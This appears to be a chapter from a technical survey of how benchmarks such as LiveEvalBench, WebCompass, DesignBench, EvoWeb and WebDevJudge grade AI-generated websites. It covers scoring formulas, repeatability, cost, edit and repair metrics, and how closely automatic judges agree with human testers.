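*LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) gave 100 requests to 11 models and divided the grading among three agents, which together award up to 90 points. A build evaluator installs and starts the project, and awards up to 15 points for how smoothly this goes. It may make small repairs to configuration files, so a project with a forgotten setting loses some points, whereas WebCompass might give it zero for everything that depends on a working page. A code evaluator awards up to 30 points, half for code quality and half for following explicit requirements, such as the use of Vue. A browser evaluator, which has no access to the code, awards up to 45 points, half for appearance and half for interaction.

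The criteria are the same for every model, but the specific checks differ from page to page. To judge interaction, the browser evaluator identifies the buttons and panels on the page, then hovers over them and clicks them. Each request also has its own criteria. For a data dashboard, one is that the user can rotate and zoom a 3D map. These request-specific criteria have no separate points in the published ranking, so the ranking is weaker evidence than WebCompass's specification score of whether a site does what the user asked for.

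This freedom helps the agent test pages that most scripts couldn't. One model built a board for gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, on a canvas element. A canvas is a drawing surface whose contents don't appear in the DOM, so no locator can find a game piece there. The agent previewed where a click would land, placed a black piece and a white one, and compared them in a screenshot.

In another case the agent had to check whether a button changed when the pointer was over it. It hovered, took a screenshot, saw nothing unusual, tried again and failed the page. But it had never looked at the button without the pointer over it, so it had nothing to compare the screenshots with. A script that recorded the button's colour before and after hovering would have avoided this mistake.

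Adapting the checks also puts models that add useful controls at an unfair disadvantage. The browser evaluator makes one check for each interactive element, up to five, and a single failed check loses all the points for that criterion. If every button has a 95% chance of working, a page with one button passes 95% of the time, but a page with five passes only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

On LiveEvalBench, Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 70.71 points out of 90, followed by GLM 5.1 and GPT-5.5, and Qwen3.5-27B came last with 54.61. The models differed most in the browser evaluator's part, with scores from 19.79 to 32.74 out of 45. Average totals fell 13%, from 63.8 on the easiest requests to 55.5 on the hardest. By comparison, Gemini 3 Pro lost 58% of its specification score between WebCompass's easy and hard tasks. The two benchmarks use different tasks and models, and they also calculate scores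 differently. LiveEvalBench adds its parts together, so a page can earn points for building smoothly and having tidy code even when the request is hard.

### Fairness, repeatability and cost

WebCompass and LiveEvalBench both set the criteria before the page is examined and leave the judge to work out how to check them. This is fairer, since all three carts could pass. A scripted test, though, nearly always gives the same page the same verdict.

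Agents may score the same page differently each time they evaluate it. On LiveEvalBench, the scores for a single request had an average standard deviation of 23.81 points when the agents evaluated each page once. Wang and colleagues therefore run every evaluation three times and use the majority verdict on each criterion, which reduces the standard deviation to 17.62 points. That is still more than the 16 points between the best and worst models. Averaging over 100 requests reduces the uncertainty in a model's overall score to about 1.8 points, if the errors are independent. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore clearly distinct, but a lead of a point or two may be due to chance.

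Scores also depend on how the judging is divided among agents. On 70 of the projects, Wang and colleagues had one agent cover all the criteria in a single pass. It gave 21 projects zero and the other 49 full marks. The average was 63.0, compared with 43.6 from the three specialised agents for the same sites.

Differences of this kind make it risky to compare agent-judged scores from different papers, even when they use the same tests. In *WebGrader*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 52.01% on WebGen-Bench, higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Luo and colleagues measured 61.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In October 2026, *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* reported 40.1% for Claude Code and 49.0% for its own system. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) had reached 85.6% in January, with a picture of the home page as extra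 input. The harness, the input and the browser agent can all change between papers, and readers can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

A grader can recover some repeatability by having a model plan the test and a program carry it out. Chen and colleagues' grader first derives the necessary sequences of actions from the request alone. It then looks at the page to find the right buttons and writes a Playwright script for each sequence. If the page lacks a button, the sequence is kept and fails. A model then judges the recorded evidence, and it may pass the page only if the script performed the required action. This rule is meant to prevent a common false pass, in which an agent sees a message such as "Added to cart" and passes the page without checking the cart.

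*The Verification Horizon* (2026), which uses graders to train coding models, describes a similar setup. The paper calls fully autonomous visual judging impractical because it is expensive and mistakes compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only 82% of the time. In the paper's grader, a Playwright server carries out the actions and records them, and a model scores the recording. The drawback is that the model can't try something else if the recording is inconclusive.

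WebCompass's judge costs an average of $4.66 per task with Claude Opus 4.5, so grading one model's 326 generation tasks would cost about $1,500, or about $4,600 for three repetitions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 halves the price and Claude Haiku 4.5 cuts it to $1.02 per task, but their scores agree less well with those of human testers. Other benchmarks save money by limiting the judge. *Vibe Code Bench*, for example, stops its agent after 100 steps.

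Human testers cost more than the strongest judge, but the judge seems to save less in wages than in time and organisation. Lu and colleagues estimated that a human tester would need at least a minute for each of WebGen-Bench's 647 cases, or 10.8 hours and $377.80 in all. At the same rate, a WebCompass checklist of 10 to 16 items would cost between $5.80 and $9.30, though this is a low estimate because many items would take longer than a minute. An agent can grade hundreds of sites overnight, and nobody has to recruit and train new testers for each new model.

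## How are editing and repair scored?

When someone asks a model to add a discount code field to a shopping cart, the field should work and everything else should stay the same. Graders of edits and repairs therefore have to check whether the model broke anything as well as whether it made the requested change. Unlike graders of new pages, they can compare the output with the original page, and usually with an example of a correct result too.

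### Where the tasks come from

WebCompass has 600 editing tasks and 600 repair tasks. The model also receives screenshots in half of each set. All 1,200 tasks start from the same 50 prototype sites. Lei and colleagues took pages from an existing collection, kept those with 32,000 to 64,000 characters of code, and had GPT-4o review them. They chose 50 by hand from the 81 that scored at least nine out of ten, and made a single-page and a multi-page version of each.

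An editing task requires one or more of 16 kinds of change, mostly large additions such as a sortable table, a file upload with a progress bar, an animated page transition or a complete shopping cart. The request describes what the user should be able to see and do, but not how to write the code.

A language model creates each repair task by damaging a prototype with faults of 11 kinds. Seven affect the layout: covered elements, crowding, overlapping text, misalignment, poor contrast, overflow and distorted sizes. Two affect the structure of the HTML, such as a heading tag that becomes a plain `div`. The other two are controls that no longer respond and missing attributes, such as the text description of an image. Lei and colleagues drew up this list after studying over 200 community submissions on V0, a service that generates web interfaces, along with related bug reports. They record every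 damaging change, so they can reverse it exactly. The model being tested is told how many faults to fix and gets a description of all 11 kinds, but must find which ones are present. In the version with screenshots, it also sees a picture of the undamaged page, which is a strong hint.

DesignBench draws its editing tasks from the histories of 541 React projects from V0 and 1,349 Vue projects from a similar service, Vue0. These histories include the users' requests and the code before and after each step. Five doctoral students kept only the steps with a clear request and an excellent result. The 359 editing tasks consist of these steps and 146 versions that GPT-4o translated into Angular or plain HTML/JavaScript. Because the selection leaves out requests that V0 and Vue0 handled badly, the tasks are probably easier than a typical user's requests.

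For DesignBench's repair task, the students picked out 111 pages with display faults and fixed them by hand, which took about 13 minutes a page. Misalignment made up 42.2% of the faults. None of the six fault categories covers broken controls, so the repair score covers only fixes to how pages look.

### Measuring where the code changed

DesignBench compares the model's changes with those in the reference solution. Its software parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and lists the additions, deletions and modifications that lead from the old version to the new one. If *A* is the set of changes in the reference and *B* the set in the model's answer, the code modification location similarity is

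CMLS = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose a user wants the cart's "Add one" button to be green and to read "Add a mug". The reference edit changes only the colour and the label. The model's edit changes both but also enlarges the total. Two of the three changes appear in both edits, so CMLS is 2/3, or 0.67.

Code modification content similarity (CMCS) also depends on what the model wrote. It scores each matching pair of changes from 0 to 1 with CodeBLEU, a code-similarity measure, and divides the sum by the same |*A* ∪ *B*|. If the label is identical (1.0) and the model's green differs (say 0.7), CMCS is (1.0 + 0.7)/3, or 0.57. Both measures penalise the unrequested change.

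They also penalise correct solutions that differ from the reference. In the following example, a banner covers the "Add one" button because it has a higher `z-index`, the number that decides which element lies on top:

```css
/* Faulty page */
.banner { position: relative; z-index: 10; }
#add    { position: relative; z-index: 2; }

/* Reference repair: lower the banner */
.banner { position: relative; z-index: 1; }

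/* Another correct repair: raise the button */
#add    { position: relative; z-index: 11; }
```

Both repairs uncover the button, but they change different rules and their edits don't overlap, so a model that raises the button gets a CMLS of 0/2 and a CMCS of zero. A model that lowers the banner only to 5 gets a CMLS of 1, even though the banner still covers the button.

The published scores suggest that such differences are common. In the 2025 results, GPT-4o as judge gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's edits to vanilla pages an average of 9.15 out of 10, but their CMLS was only 0.586. Claude's repairs to vanilla pages had a slightly higher CMLS, 0.609, but a much lower judge score, 7.18. Xiao and colleagues conclude from the low overlap that models have trouble finding the code that needs to change, but these numbers alone are weak evidence for that, because the judge gave high scores to many edits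 that differed from the reference.

Other results support the conclusion better, at least for repair. When Xiao and colleagues asked nine models to name the display faults on a page, average accuracy was 27%, and the best model, GPT-4o, reached 40%. In repair, the models most often failed by making no repair, the wrong repair or only part of the right one. In editing, unnecessary changes were among the main problems. Seeing the page helped surprisingly little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's repairs scored 6.70 with only the code, 5.81 with only the picture, and 6.85 with both.

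### How WebCompass grades a patch

In WebCompass, the model answers with a patch made of search-and-replace blocks, each quoting some text from a file and giving its replacement. The software applies the blocks to the site and discards any whose quoted text doesn't match the file, so the model can lose a sound edit by misquoting one line. The software then takes screenshots in a headless browser.

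A model judge then scores the result. It sees the request, the original code, the patch, the build and runtime logs, and screenshots from before and after. For repairs it also has the reference patch and a picture of the intended page. It gives each requested change or fault up to ten points in three categories, which correspond roughly to whether the patch runs and addresses the right thing, whether the interactions work, and whether the page looks right. These are the results from April 2026, on a scale of 0 to 100:

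| Model | Editing: Instruction Targeting | Editing: Feature Integrity | Editing: Style Conformance | Repair: Root-Cause Targeting | Repair: Interaction Integrity | Repair: Reference Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.86 | 65.82 | 60.83 | 48.45 | 85.54 | 65.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 69.52 | 65.14 | 58.16 | 54.16 | 87.30 | 72.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.97 | 62.70 | 56.63 | 41.24 | 79.33 | 58.70 |
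| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.06 | 53.71 | 45.51 | 40.44 | 80.63 | 61.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 27.74 | 25.48 | 23.53 | 27.30 | 68.87 | 46.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 20.57 | 20.97 | 17.93 | 19.32 | 50.71 | 31.35 |

This judge infers from code and still images whether a control works, without clicking anything as the agent that grades WebCompass's generation tasks does. Its instructions make the visual result the main sign of success. How often this affects WebCompass's scores is unknown, but Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) operated the pages that models had written or changed in *ProductWebBench*. Of the 1,322 runs in which the required elements were present, 29.5% failed the interaction checks.

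Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.30 for Interaction Integrity and 54.16 for Root-Cause Targeting because nine of the 11 kinds of fault are visual or structural and seldom affect how the page behaves. If the fault is poor text contrast, for example, a patch that does nothing leaves every button working. Lei and colleagues therefore call preservation nearly automatic, and a high Interaction Integrity score is weak evidence of skill. Even so, Qwen3-VL-30B scored only 50.71. Weak models may have broken working elements, or the judge may have deducted points for elements they failed to repair.

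The division into nine and two is also rather loose. The banner that covers the "Add one" button blocks clicks, but WebCompass classifies it as a layout fault. A missing image description counts as an interaction fault, though it doesn't block clicks.

Models score low on Root-Cause Targeting mainly because they leave faults unaddressed. Such faults made up 49% of Gemini 3 Pro's repair errors and 74% of Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking's. Results were also unstable across repeated attempts. Gemini 3 Pro's root-cause score fell from 50.95 to 31.31 when it tried each task in a subset four times and only the worst attempt counted.

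### The hardest edits and faults

Lei and colleagues broke the scores down by type for the three best models. Shopping carts and multi-step forms were the easiest additions, while parallax scrolling (where layers of the page move at different speeds), page transitions and particle effects were the hardest. Animations may be harder to write, but the grading may also explain some of their low scores, because a judge that relies on still pictures can't see motion.

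Models reliably fixed unresponsive controls, invalid nesting and overlapping text. They did worst on semantic errors, such as a heading marked up as a `div`, and next worst on crowding and missing attributes. A `div` can look exactly like a heading, so a screenshot doesn't reveal the error. Invalid nesting is often invisible too, but it breaks a formal rule that a model can check in the code, whereas whether a line of text should be a heading depends on what it means.

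In editing, the main problem was incomplete work. Missing features accounted for 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's errors and half-finished ones for another 30%. For Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct, missing features alone made up 76% of errors. WebCompass uses the harmonic mean here too, which heavily penalizes inconsistent results. GPT-5.2 had a higher average than Gemini 3 Pro on 13 of the 16 kinds of edit but a lower overall score because of a few very poor results.

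The median edit changed between 646 and 1,976 lines, depending on the model, while the median repair changed only 16 to 19. Claude Opus 4.5's edits were about three times as large as those of the Gemini models but scored only slightly better. Its longer patches may implement features more completely, or they may just use more code to do the same thing.

Most repairs were about as long as the reference, but a few were much longer. Among closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, new faults made up 8% to 12% of repair errors. Lei and colleagues blame over-editing, which is plausible because every extra line could break something. But they report patch sizes and new faults separately, so it is unclear whether the new faults came from the long patches.

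### Does each repair have only one correct solution?

Lei and colleagues state that reversing the injected change ensures "a uniquely correct, runnable solution". This usefully ensures that every task can be solved, but different code can also be correct. The banner example has at least two correct repairs, and a developer could separate two crowded buttons with a margin on either one or with a gap in their container. If the original distance was 16 pixels, 12 would probably work just as well for users.

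This is less of a problem because the WebCompass judge can accept solutions that differ from the original text. But the judge has the reference patch when it decides whether a repair targets the root cause, and it scores appearance by closeness to the original page, so the 12-pixel repair could easily lose points. One way to measure the effect would be to give the judge repairs that people had confirmed as correct but that differed from the reference.

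ProductWebBench tests its graders in a related way, admitting a task only if the reference solution passed every check and a plausible wrong solution failed. All 479 reference solutions in its pool passed, and all 479 wrong solutions failed. This makes impossible tasks and obvious false passes unlikely, although a check could still reject a correct solution that nobody anticipated.

Using faults from real projects avoids the artificial damage but creates other grading problems. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) collects 619 issues from 17 open-source JavaScript repositories, which a model has to resolve by changing the repository's code. The issue reports contain 862 images, including 401 screenshots of websites. According to *FailureMem* (2026), more than 83% of the tasks require the visual information. The benchmark runs tests to check each repair, and in 69 tasks the tests compare screenshots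 pixel by pixel. This catches faults that ordinary tests can't detect, but it may also reject a sound repair that looks slightly different.

Published results on this benchmark depend heavily on the method used with the model. With GPT-4o from August 2024, *VisualRepair* (2026) resolved 25 of the 102 issues in the development set (24.5%), while an older agent resolved 10. *VisualRepair* fixed 8 of 14 issues in one repository and none of 37 in another. GPT-4o is now very old, so these figures are useful for comparing methods but don't show what current models can do.

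Most faulty web pages come without such tests. *WebWorld* therefore proposes rerunning the page in a browser after each repair and accepting the repair only if it makes progress on the fault and preserves the rest of the page.

### Keeping the rest of a site working

ProductWebBench directly measures whether a model preserves working features as it edits. Each of its 320 change tasks starts from an existing repository and gives the model the requirements in stages. Once the model passes the checks for one stage, the benchmark reruns them after every later change.

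In the October 2026 results, only 674 of 6,979 runs on these tasks completed all the requested work. A grader that checked only the requested change would have passed all 674, but 190 of them (28.2%) failed some other check. Typical faults were a blank page elsewhere on the site, content wider than the screen or errors in the console. Some of these faults may have existed from the start, so Wu, Yang and colleagues ran the same checks on the untouched repositories. Among the 586 completed runs with the necessary records, 18.3% had broken something that demonstrably worked before, and 13.3% had done so and still failed a check at the end.

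*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, has each model build on its own earlier code. It takes 32 website requests from WebGen-Bench and adds nine follow-up requests to each, for 320 in all. To keep the follow-ups realistic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up two similar products for each site, and Claude Fable 5 turned their features into requests and tests, which people then reviewed.

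After each follow-up, a browser agent carries out five tests. One request, for a page that lists a person's links, asks for a way to pin links to the top of their group and to move them up and down:

| Type of test | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: does the new feature work? | 3 | Unpinning a link returns it to its old position |
| Integration: does it work with an earlier feature? | 1 | A link moved in the manager also moves in the preview |
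| Backward: does an earlier feature work now? | 1 | The page still shows or hides a scheduled link correctly |

The tests leave out dragging, hovering, sliders and keyboard navigation, which the browser agent can't handle reliably.

A sequence of ten requests raises the question of what to do after a failure. Web-Bench stops at the first one, while a simple average ignores the order. Nukrai and colleagues imagine a user who gives up as soon as a request scores below some threshold, and average the results over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This gives

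Grade = (*a*₁*m*₀ + *a*₂*m*₁ + … + *a*₁₀*m*₉) / 10

where *a*ᵣ is the average test score for request *r*, *m*ᵣ is the lowest score up to and including that request, and *m*₀ is 1. A model that scores 0.5 on the first request and 1 on the other nine gets a Grade of 0.50. If the 0.5 comes on the last request instead, the Grade is 0.95. The simple average is 0.95 both times.

The choice of rule has a large effect on the October 2026 scores:

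| Model | Score if the user leaves after the first imperfect request | Grade | Average over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.208 | 0.694 | 0.897 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.164 | 0.684 | 0.854 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.848 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.132 | 0.608 | 0.859 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 0.173 | 0.503 | 0.774 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.098 | 0.377 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.046 | 0.162 | 0.474 |

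The same work by Fable 5 scores 21%, 69% or 90%, depending on the scoring method. Only 8.4% of its tests failed outright, so its Grade of 0.694 doesn't mean that 31% of its features failed. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 are too close to rank. Fable 5 also came first under three judges from other companies, but it may have benefited because it wrote the requests and tests.

Nukrai and colleagues compared eight models by type of test, and all eight scored lowest on integration tests. The average Grade was 0.58 on backward tests, 0.55 on functional tests and 0.51 on integration tests. A common fault in Claude Haiku 4.5's applications was that each page kept its own copy of the data. In a shop built this way, a discount entered in the cart might never reach the checkout page. Late requests that relied on more of the earlier features also scored lower.

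Losing a feature that had worked was less common. Of the backward tests that had passed when the feature was new, 5.2% no longer passed fully. Some of these may be grading mistakes, since the browser agent agreed with a human in only about 88% of audited cases. Each request also has only one backward test, so most old features go unchecked. Checking only that the project builds would miss many errors. Qwen3.5 35B's projects failed to build after 2.5% of requests, but its pages had runtime errors after 36.6%.

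### Forgetting during a conversation

*FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in conversations. It has 100 ten-turn dialogues and 3,676 tests. A simulated user adapts each request to the current state of the page and expresses it in words or by drawing on a screenshot. A web agent then tests the site.

The forgetting rate compares how many tests from the first nine turns the page passed at the time with how many the final page passes:

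forgetting rate = 1 − (passes on the final page) / (passes at the time)

If a cart page passed 30 tests as the model added features, and the final version passes 24 of the tests from those turns, the forgetting rate is 1 − 24/30, or 20%. This is a net figure, so a model that breaks six features and later fixes six others has a rate of zero, and one that fixes more than it breaks has a negative rate. EvoWeb's 5.2% counts only losses, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

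With written requests, the forgetting rate was 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4% for GPT-4o, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A low rate is a good result only if the pass rate is high. GLM-4.1V-Thinking had a forgetting rate of 5.8%, but it passed only 18.2% of the tests, so it had few passes to lose. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards.

Forgetting usually happened when several turns concerned the same part of the page. For example, a model asked to add another button to a section would often replace the earlier one. When a request was drawn as a sketch, models copied the layout but left out the behaviour the sketch implied.

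To reduce forgetting, Wu, Xue and colleagues also had a web agent check the new page against all the instructions so far, then had the model rewrite the page. This cut GPT-4o's forgetting rate from 21.4% to 0.4% and raised its pass rate from 56.0% to 65.3%. When the agent checked only the latest instruction, the forgetting rate was still 16.1%. Repeating all the earlier instructions without an agent reduced it to 6.3%.

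## Do the automatic graders agree with human testers?

Researchers check an automatic grader by having people test some of the same pages and comparing the results. They use different measures of agreement, and a grader can look excellent on one and mediocre on another.

### Three measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the share of verdicts on which a human tester and the grader agree. It is easy to understand, but it makes a grader look better than it is when most verdicts are the same. If human testers pass 90% of a benchmark's tests, a grader that passes every test without checking the page will agree with them 90% of the time.

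Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side gives a "pass" or a "fail". For the grader that passes everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Pearson correlation compares scores instead of verdicts. If *x* stands for the human scores, *y* for the grader's scores, and *x̄* and *ȳ* for their averages, then

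*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

The correlation coefficient *r* is 1 when the grader's scores rise in a straight line with the human scores. A grader that gave every page 20 points too many would still have an *r* of 1.

Suppose a person and a grader both check four shopping carts against a ten-item checklist:

| Cart | Items the person passes | Items the grader passes | Items on which they disagree |
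|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 4 |

For each cart, the person passes two items that the grader fails, and the grader passes two that the person fails. These disagreements cancel out, so the totals match and *r* is 1. But they agree on only 24 of the 40 items (60%), and because each passes half of the items, kappa is only 0.2. This grader would rank the carts perfectly but be nearly useless to a developer who wants to know which button is broken.

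### What the benchmarks' own checks found

Three benchmarks from 2026 compared their judges with people, using quite different units:

| Benchmark and judge | What people also graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WebCompass, Claude Opus 4.5 | 200 samples across generation, editing and repair | *r* = 0.93, 0.94 and 0.96 |
| JoyFrontBench, GPT-5.5 | 726 pass-or-fail criteria | 83.47% agreement, κ = 0.651 |
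| JoyFrontBench, GPT-5.5 | Scores for 30 problems, added up from those criteria | *r* = 0.807 |
| JoyFrontBench, GPT-5.5 | 15 comparisons with a reference page | 86.67% agreement |
| EvoWeb, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 functional tests | 87.0% agreement, κ = 0.69 |
| EvoWeb, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 integration tests | 88.0% agreement, κ = 0.74 |
| EvoWeb, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 backward tests | 88.0% agreement, κ = 0.71 |

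WebCompass has the highest correlation, 0.96, but that doesn't show that it has the best judge. Correlation doesn't measure how often the judge and the person agreed on individual checklist items. It also depends on how much the pages differ in quality. WebCompass tests both weak and strong models, and a page with half its features missing is easy to rank below a complete one. If all the pages were fairly good, the same judge making the same mistakes would have a lower *r*.

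The comparison is fairer within WebCompass, where Lei and colleagues tried three judges. On generation tasks, the correlation with human scores was 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All three correlations were higher on editing and repair tasks, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the narrower range of possible solutions.

*JoyFrontBench* has the most careful procedure of the three. Two people judged each criterion without seeing each other's decisions or the model's name, and a third settled disagreements. The automatic judge differed from the final human decision on 120 of the 726 criteria, or about one in six. It was slightly lenient, scoring problems an average of 3.6 points too high out of 100. The typical error on a single problem was much larger, at 63% of the standard deviation of the human scores. The 15 comparisons are too few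 to estimate the match rate precisely, since 13 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 96%.

The agreement and kappa figures together imply a chance agreement of about 53%, so roughly 60% of the verdicts must have been of one kind and 40% of the other. Task scores in the benchmark's main results average 87.69%, which suggests that failures are much rarer there. Raw agreement may well be higher on those pages because passes are common, but kappa is hard to predict.

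An error rate of one in six also matters more for JoyFrontBench's application-level score than for an average over hundreds of criteria, where errors partly cancel out. An application passes only if it meets every essential criterion. If it had six such criteria and the judge's errors were independent, all six verdicts would be right only 34% of the time. *JoyFrontBench* lists a direct check of these application-level decisions as future work.

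### Where EvoWeb's judge goes wrong

Nukrai and colleagues publish the full set of verdicts for EvoWeb's 300 audited tests, which shows the direction of the errors:

| Human verdict | Judge: fail | Judge: partial | Judge: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 48 | 7 | 7 |
| Partial | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Pass | 4 | 4 | 204 |

The judge gave full marks to 204 of the 212 tests that people passed (96%) and at least some credit to 14 of the 62 that people failed (23%). So it was more likely to be too lenient on a failed test than too strict on a passed one. A judge that answered "pass" every time would have agreed with people on 70.7% of these tests, so this judge's overall agreement of 87.7% is less impressive than it sounds, though a kappa of 0.72 is still good.

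The leniency was clearest on integration tests, which check whether a new feature works with an older one. People gave them an average score of 0.720, and the judge gave 0.770. On functional tests the averages were almost identical, at 0.775 from people and 0.770 from the judge. So in this sample, people scored integration lower than new features, while the judge scored both the same. Integration tests also had the lowest scores in EvoWeb's main results, and if the judge was equally lenient there, the real gap between them and the other tests is wider.

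The way people checked the judge's results probably raised the agreement. They reviewed the screenshots and actions the judge had recorded, with its verdict hidden, and opened the application themselves only when this evidence wasn't enough. Agreement was 95.0% on the 261 tests they could settle from the recording, but 38.5% on the 39 for which they had to open the application. Those 39 are the ambiguous cases, so the judge isn't that unreliable in general. But a person who relies on the judge's screenshots can't notice a fault in a part of the application the judge never reached. A stricter study would have people test every page from scratch.

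Nukrai and colleagues, who adopted WebGen-Bench's testing method, also cite an earlier check of that benchmark that found 86% to 94% agreement with human annotators. Wang and colleagues report close alignment with experts for LiveEvalBench. This is easier to believe for averages over many requests than for single pages, because repeated evaluations of the same page differ widely and so can't all match a person's evaluation.

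### Choosing the better of two websites

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave judges the harder task of choosing the better of two websites built for the same request. They began with 10,501 requests from a public site where users vote between pages built by two models. They removed duplicates, harmful or unclear requests, and requests that involved little interaction. They also dropped pairs in which a page failed to start or came up blank, which would have been the easiest to judge. Sampling and a manual check left 654 pairs.

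Before testing any automatic grader, Li and colleagues checked whether people agree with each other. Two experts compared 100 pairs and agreed on only 65.0% of them. They agreed with the original voters on 53.0%. With ties left out, the two experts agreed on 91.3% of the remaining pairs, so they had mostly disagreed about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

To make the labels more consistent, Li and colleagues gave the annotators a rubric tree for each request, which breaks it into yes-or-no checks on three branches. For the shopping cart, the checks might be whether a customer can buy mugs ("intention"), whether the page shows a total ("static"), and whether pressing "Add one" changes the total ("dynamic"). Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the trees, with about 30 checks each. In a trial on 50 pairs, agreement between annotators rose to 90.0% with these trees, close to the 92.0% they reached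 with trees written by people.

The final labels are more consistent than public votes but reflect a narrower point of view. Two of the paper's authors did the labelling, following guidelines to put working features before looks and to avoid ties where they could. A judge that disagrees with their labels might still agree with many ordinary users.

Li and colleagues then tested 17 language models and one agent. The models received the code and, if they could read images, a screenshot of each page as it first loads. Some of the results:

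| Grader | Method | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | Compare the two pages | 84.56% |
| GPT-4.1 | Compare the two pages | 70.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Compare the two pages | 70.18% |
| GPT-4.1 | Score each page separately | 60.86% |
| Agent with UI-TARS-1.5 | Operate each page separately | 60.55% |

Always choosing the second page would have scored 42.2%. Every model did better when comparing two pages side by side than when scoring them separately. When a model scores pages separately, it must apply a consistent standard for a 3 or a 4 out of 5, and small shifts in that standard can reverse the order of two similar pages. Replacing the five-point scales with yes-or-no checks from the rubric trees improved separate scoring but made little difference to side-by-side comparisons.

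Ties explain much of the gap between judges and people. GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels on 83.49% of the 545 pairs with a clear winner. That is 455 correct answers, compared with 460 on the full set, so it recognised only about five of the 109 ties. This may not matter much for a leaderboard, since wins wrongly awarded in ties can cancel out, but it would add a lot of noise to training, where a model learns from every verdict.

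The pages' appearance had little influence on the judges. GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels on 69.57% of pairs when given only the code and on 60.55% when given only the screenshots. Adding the screenshots to the code raised agreement by less than a percentage point. A judge that relies mainly on code can easily miss a fault that appears only on the screen.

### Why the judges made mistakes

Some verdicts depended on which page came first. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to choose directly between two pages, then swapped their order and asked again. It chose the same page both times in 83.3% of pairs and whichever page was second in 15.8%. Recording a tie when the two answers differed didn't raise agreement, because those pairs were no more likely than others to be real ties.

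Judges also took requirements too literally. One rubric asked for a row of stars to rate the category "Demonstration", and the page had the same row under the name "Presentation". The instructions told judges to accept equivalent features, and the human annotators did, but a language model and the agent both failed the page. Scripted tests have the same problem with names, but these judges ought to be able to avoid it.

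The agent's poor result is more surprising, since it was the only grader that used the pages. Its workflow had separate stages for planning the checks, carrying them out and summing up, and errors in one stage carried over to the next. To isolate the middle stage, Li and colleagues collected 502 small tests, each with an action and an expected result. People operated the pages and found that 279 of the tests worked and 223 didn't. The error counts below follow from the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report:

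| Grader | Accuracy | Broken functions it accepted | Working functions it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 75.1% | 97 of 223 (43%) | 28 of 279 (10%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 75.1% | 42 of 223 (19%) | 83 of 279 (30%) |

The two graders are equally accurate but make opposite errors. GPT-4.1 passed broken functions because their code looked right. UI-TARS-1.5 caught most of the broken functions, but it also marked working ones as broken when it couldn't operate them. In one case it missed a "regenerate" button in the screenshot and judged the button absent. Li and colleagues combined the two methods by passing an interactive check if either grader accepted it. This raised GPT-4.1's agreement on the website pairs only from 65.0% to 66.2%, probably because accepting either verdict keeps the false passes of both.

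All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may exceed the 70% ceiling. EvoWeb's newer agent rejected outright only 4 (2%) of the 212 tests that human checkers marked as passed, while UI-TARS-1.5 rejected 30% of working functions. The comparison is loose, because EvoWeb's tests exclude actions that its agent handles badly and the human checkers relied mainly on the agent's recordings. Still, a difference this large suggests that agents have become much better at operating pages.

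There is less reason to think that judges have improved as much at predicting people's preferences. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* tested 13 judge models on code completion, programming by chat and code editing, and even the best agreed with people only 6% to 18% above chance. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of code, while people preferred shorter ones. The study didn't cover web pages, but it supports the pattern in the results above, where judges are fairly reliable at checking whether a particular action has a particular result and much less reliable at predicting which of two acceptable answers a person would prefer.

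### Do judges favour models from their own company?

WebCompass uses Claude Opus 4.5 as its judge and also ranks it as the best model overall, with 67.40 points to Gemini 3 Pro's 66.68. Lei and colleagues compared only three Claude models when choosing the judge, so their comparison couldn't reveal any bias toward certain kinds of web pages that Claude models share.

The high correlation with human scores doesn't rule out a bias toward one model either. Suppose the judge matched people perfectly except that it added five points to every page by Claude Opus 4.5. If one page in ten came from that model and human scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, *r* would still be about 0.998, even though the bonus would be seven times as large as the model's lead over Gemini.

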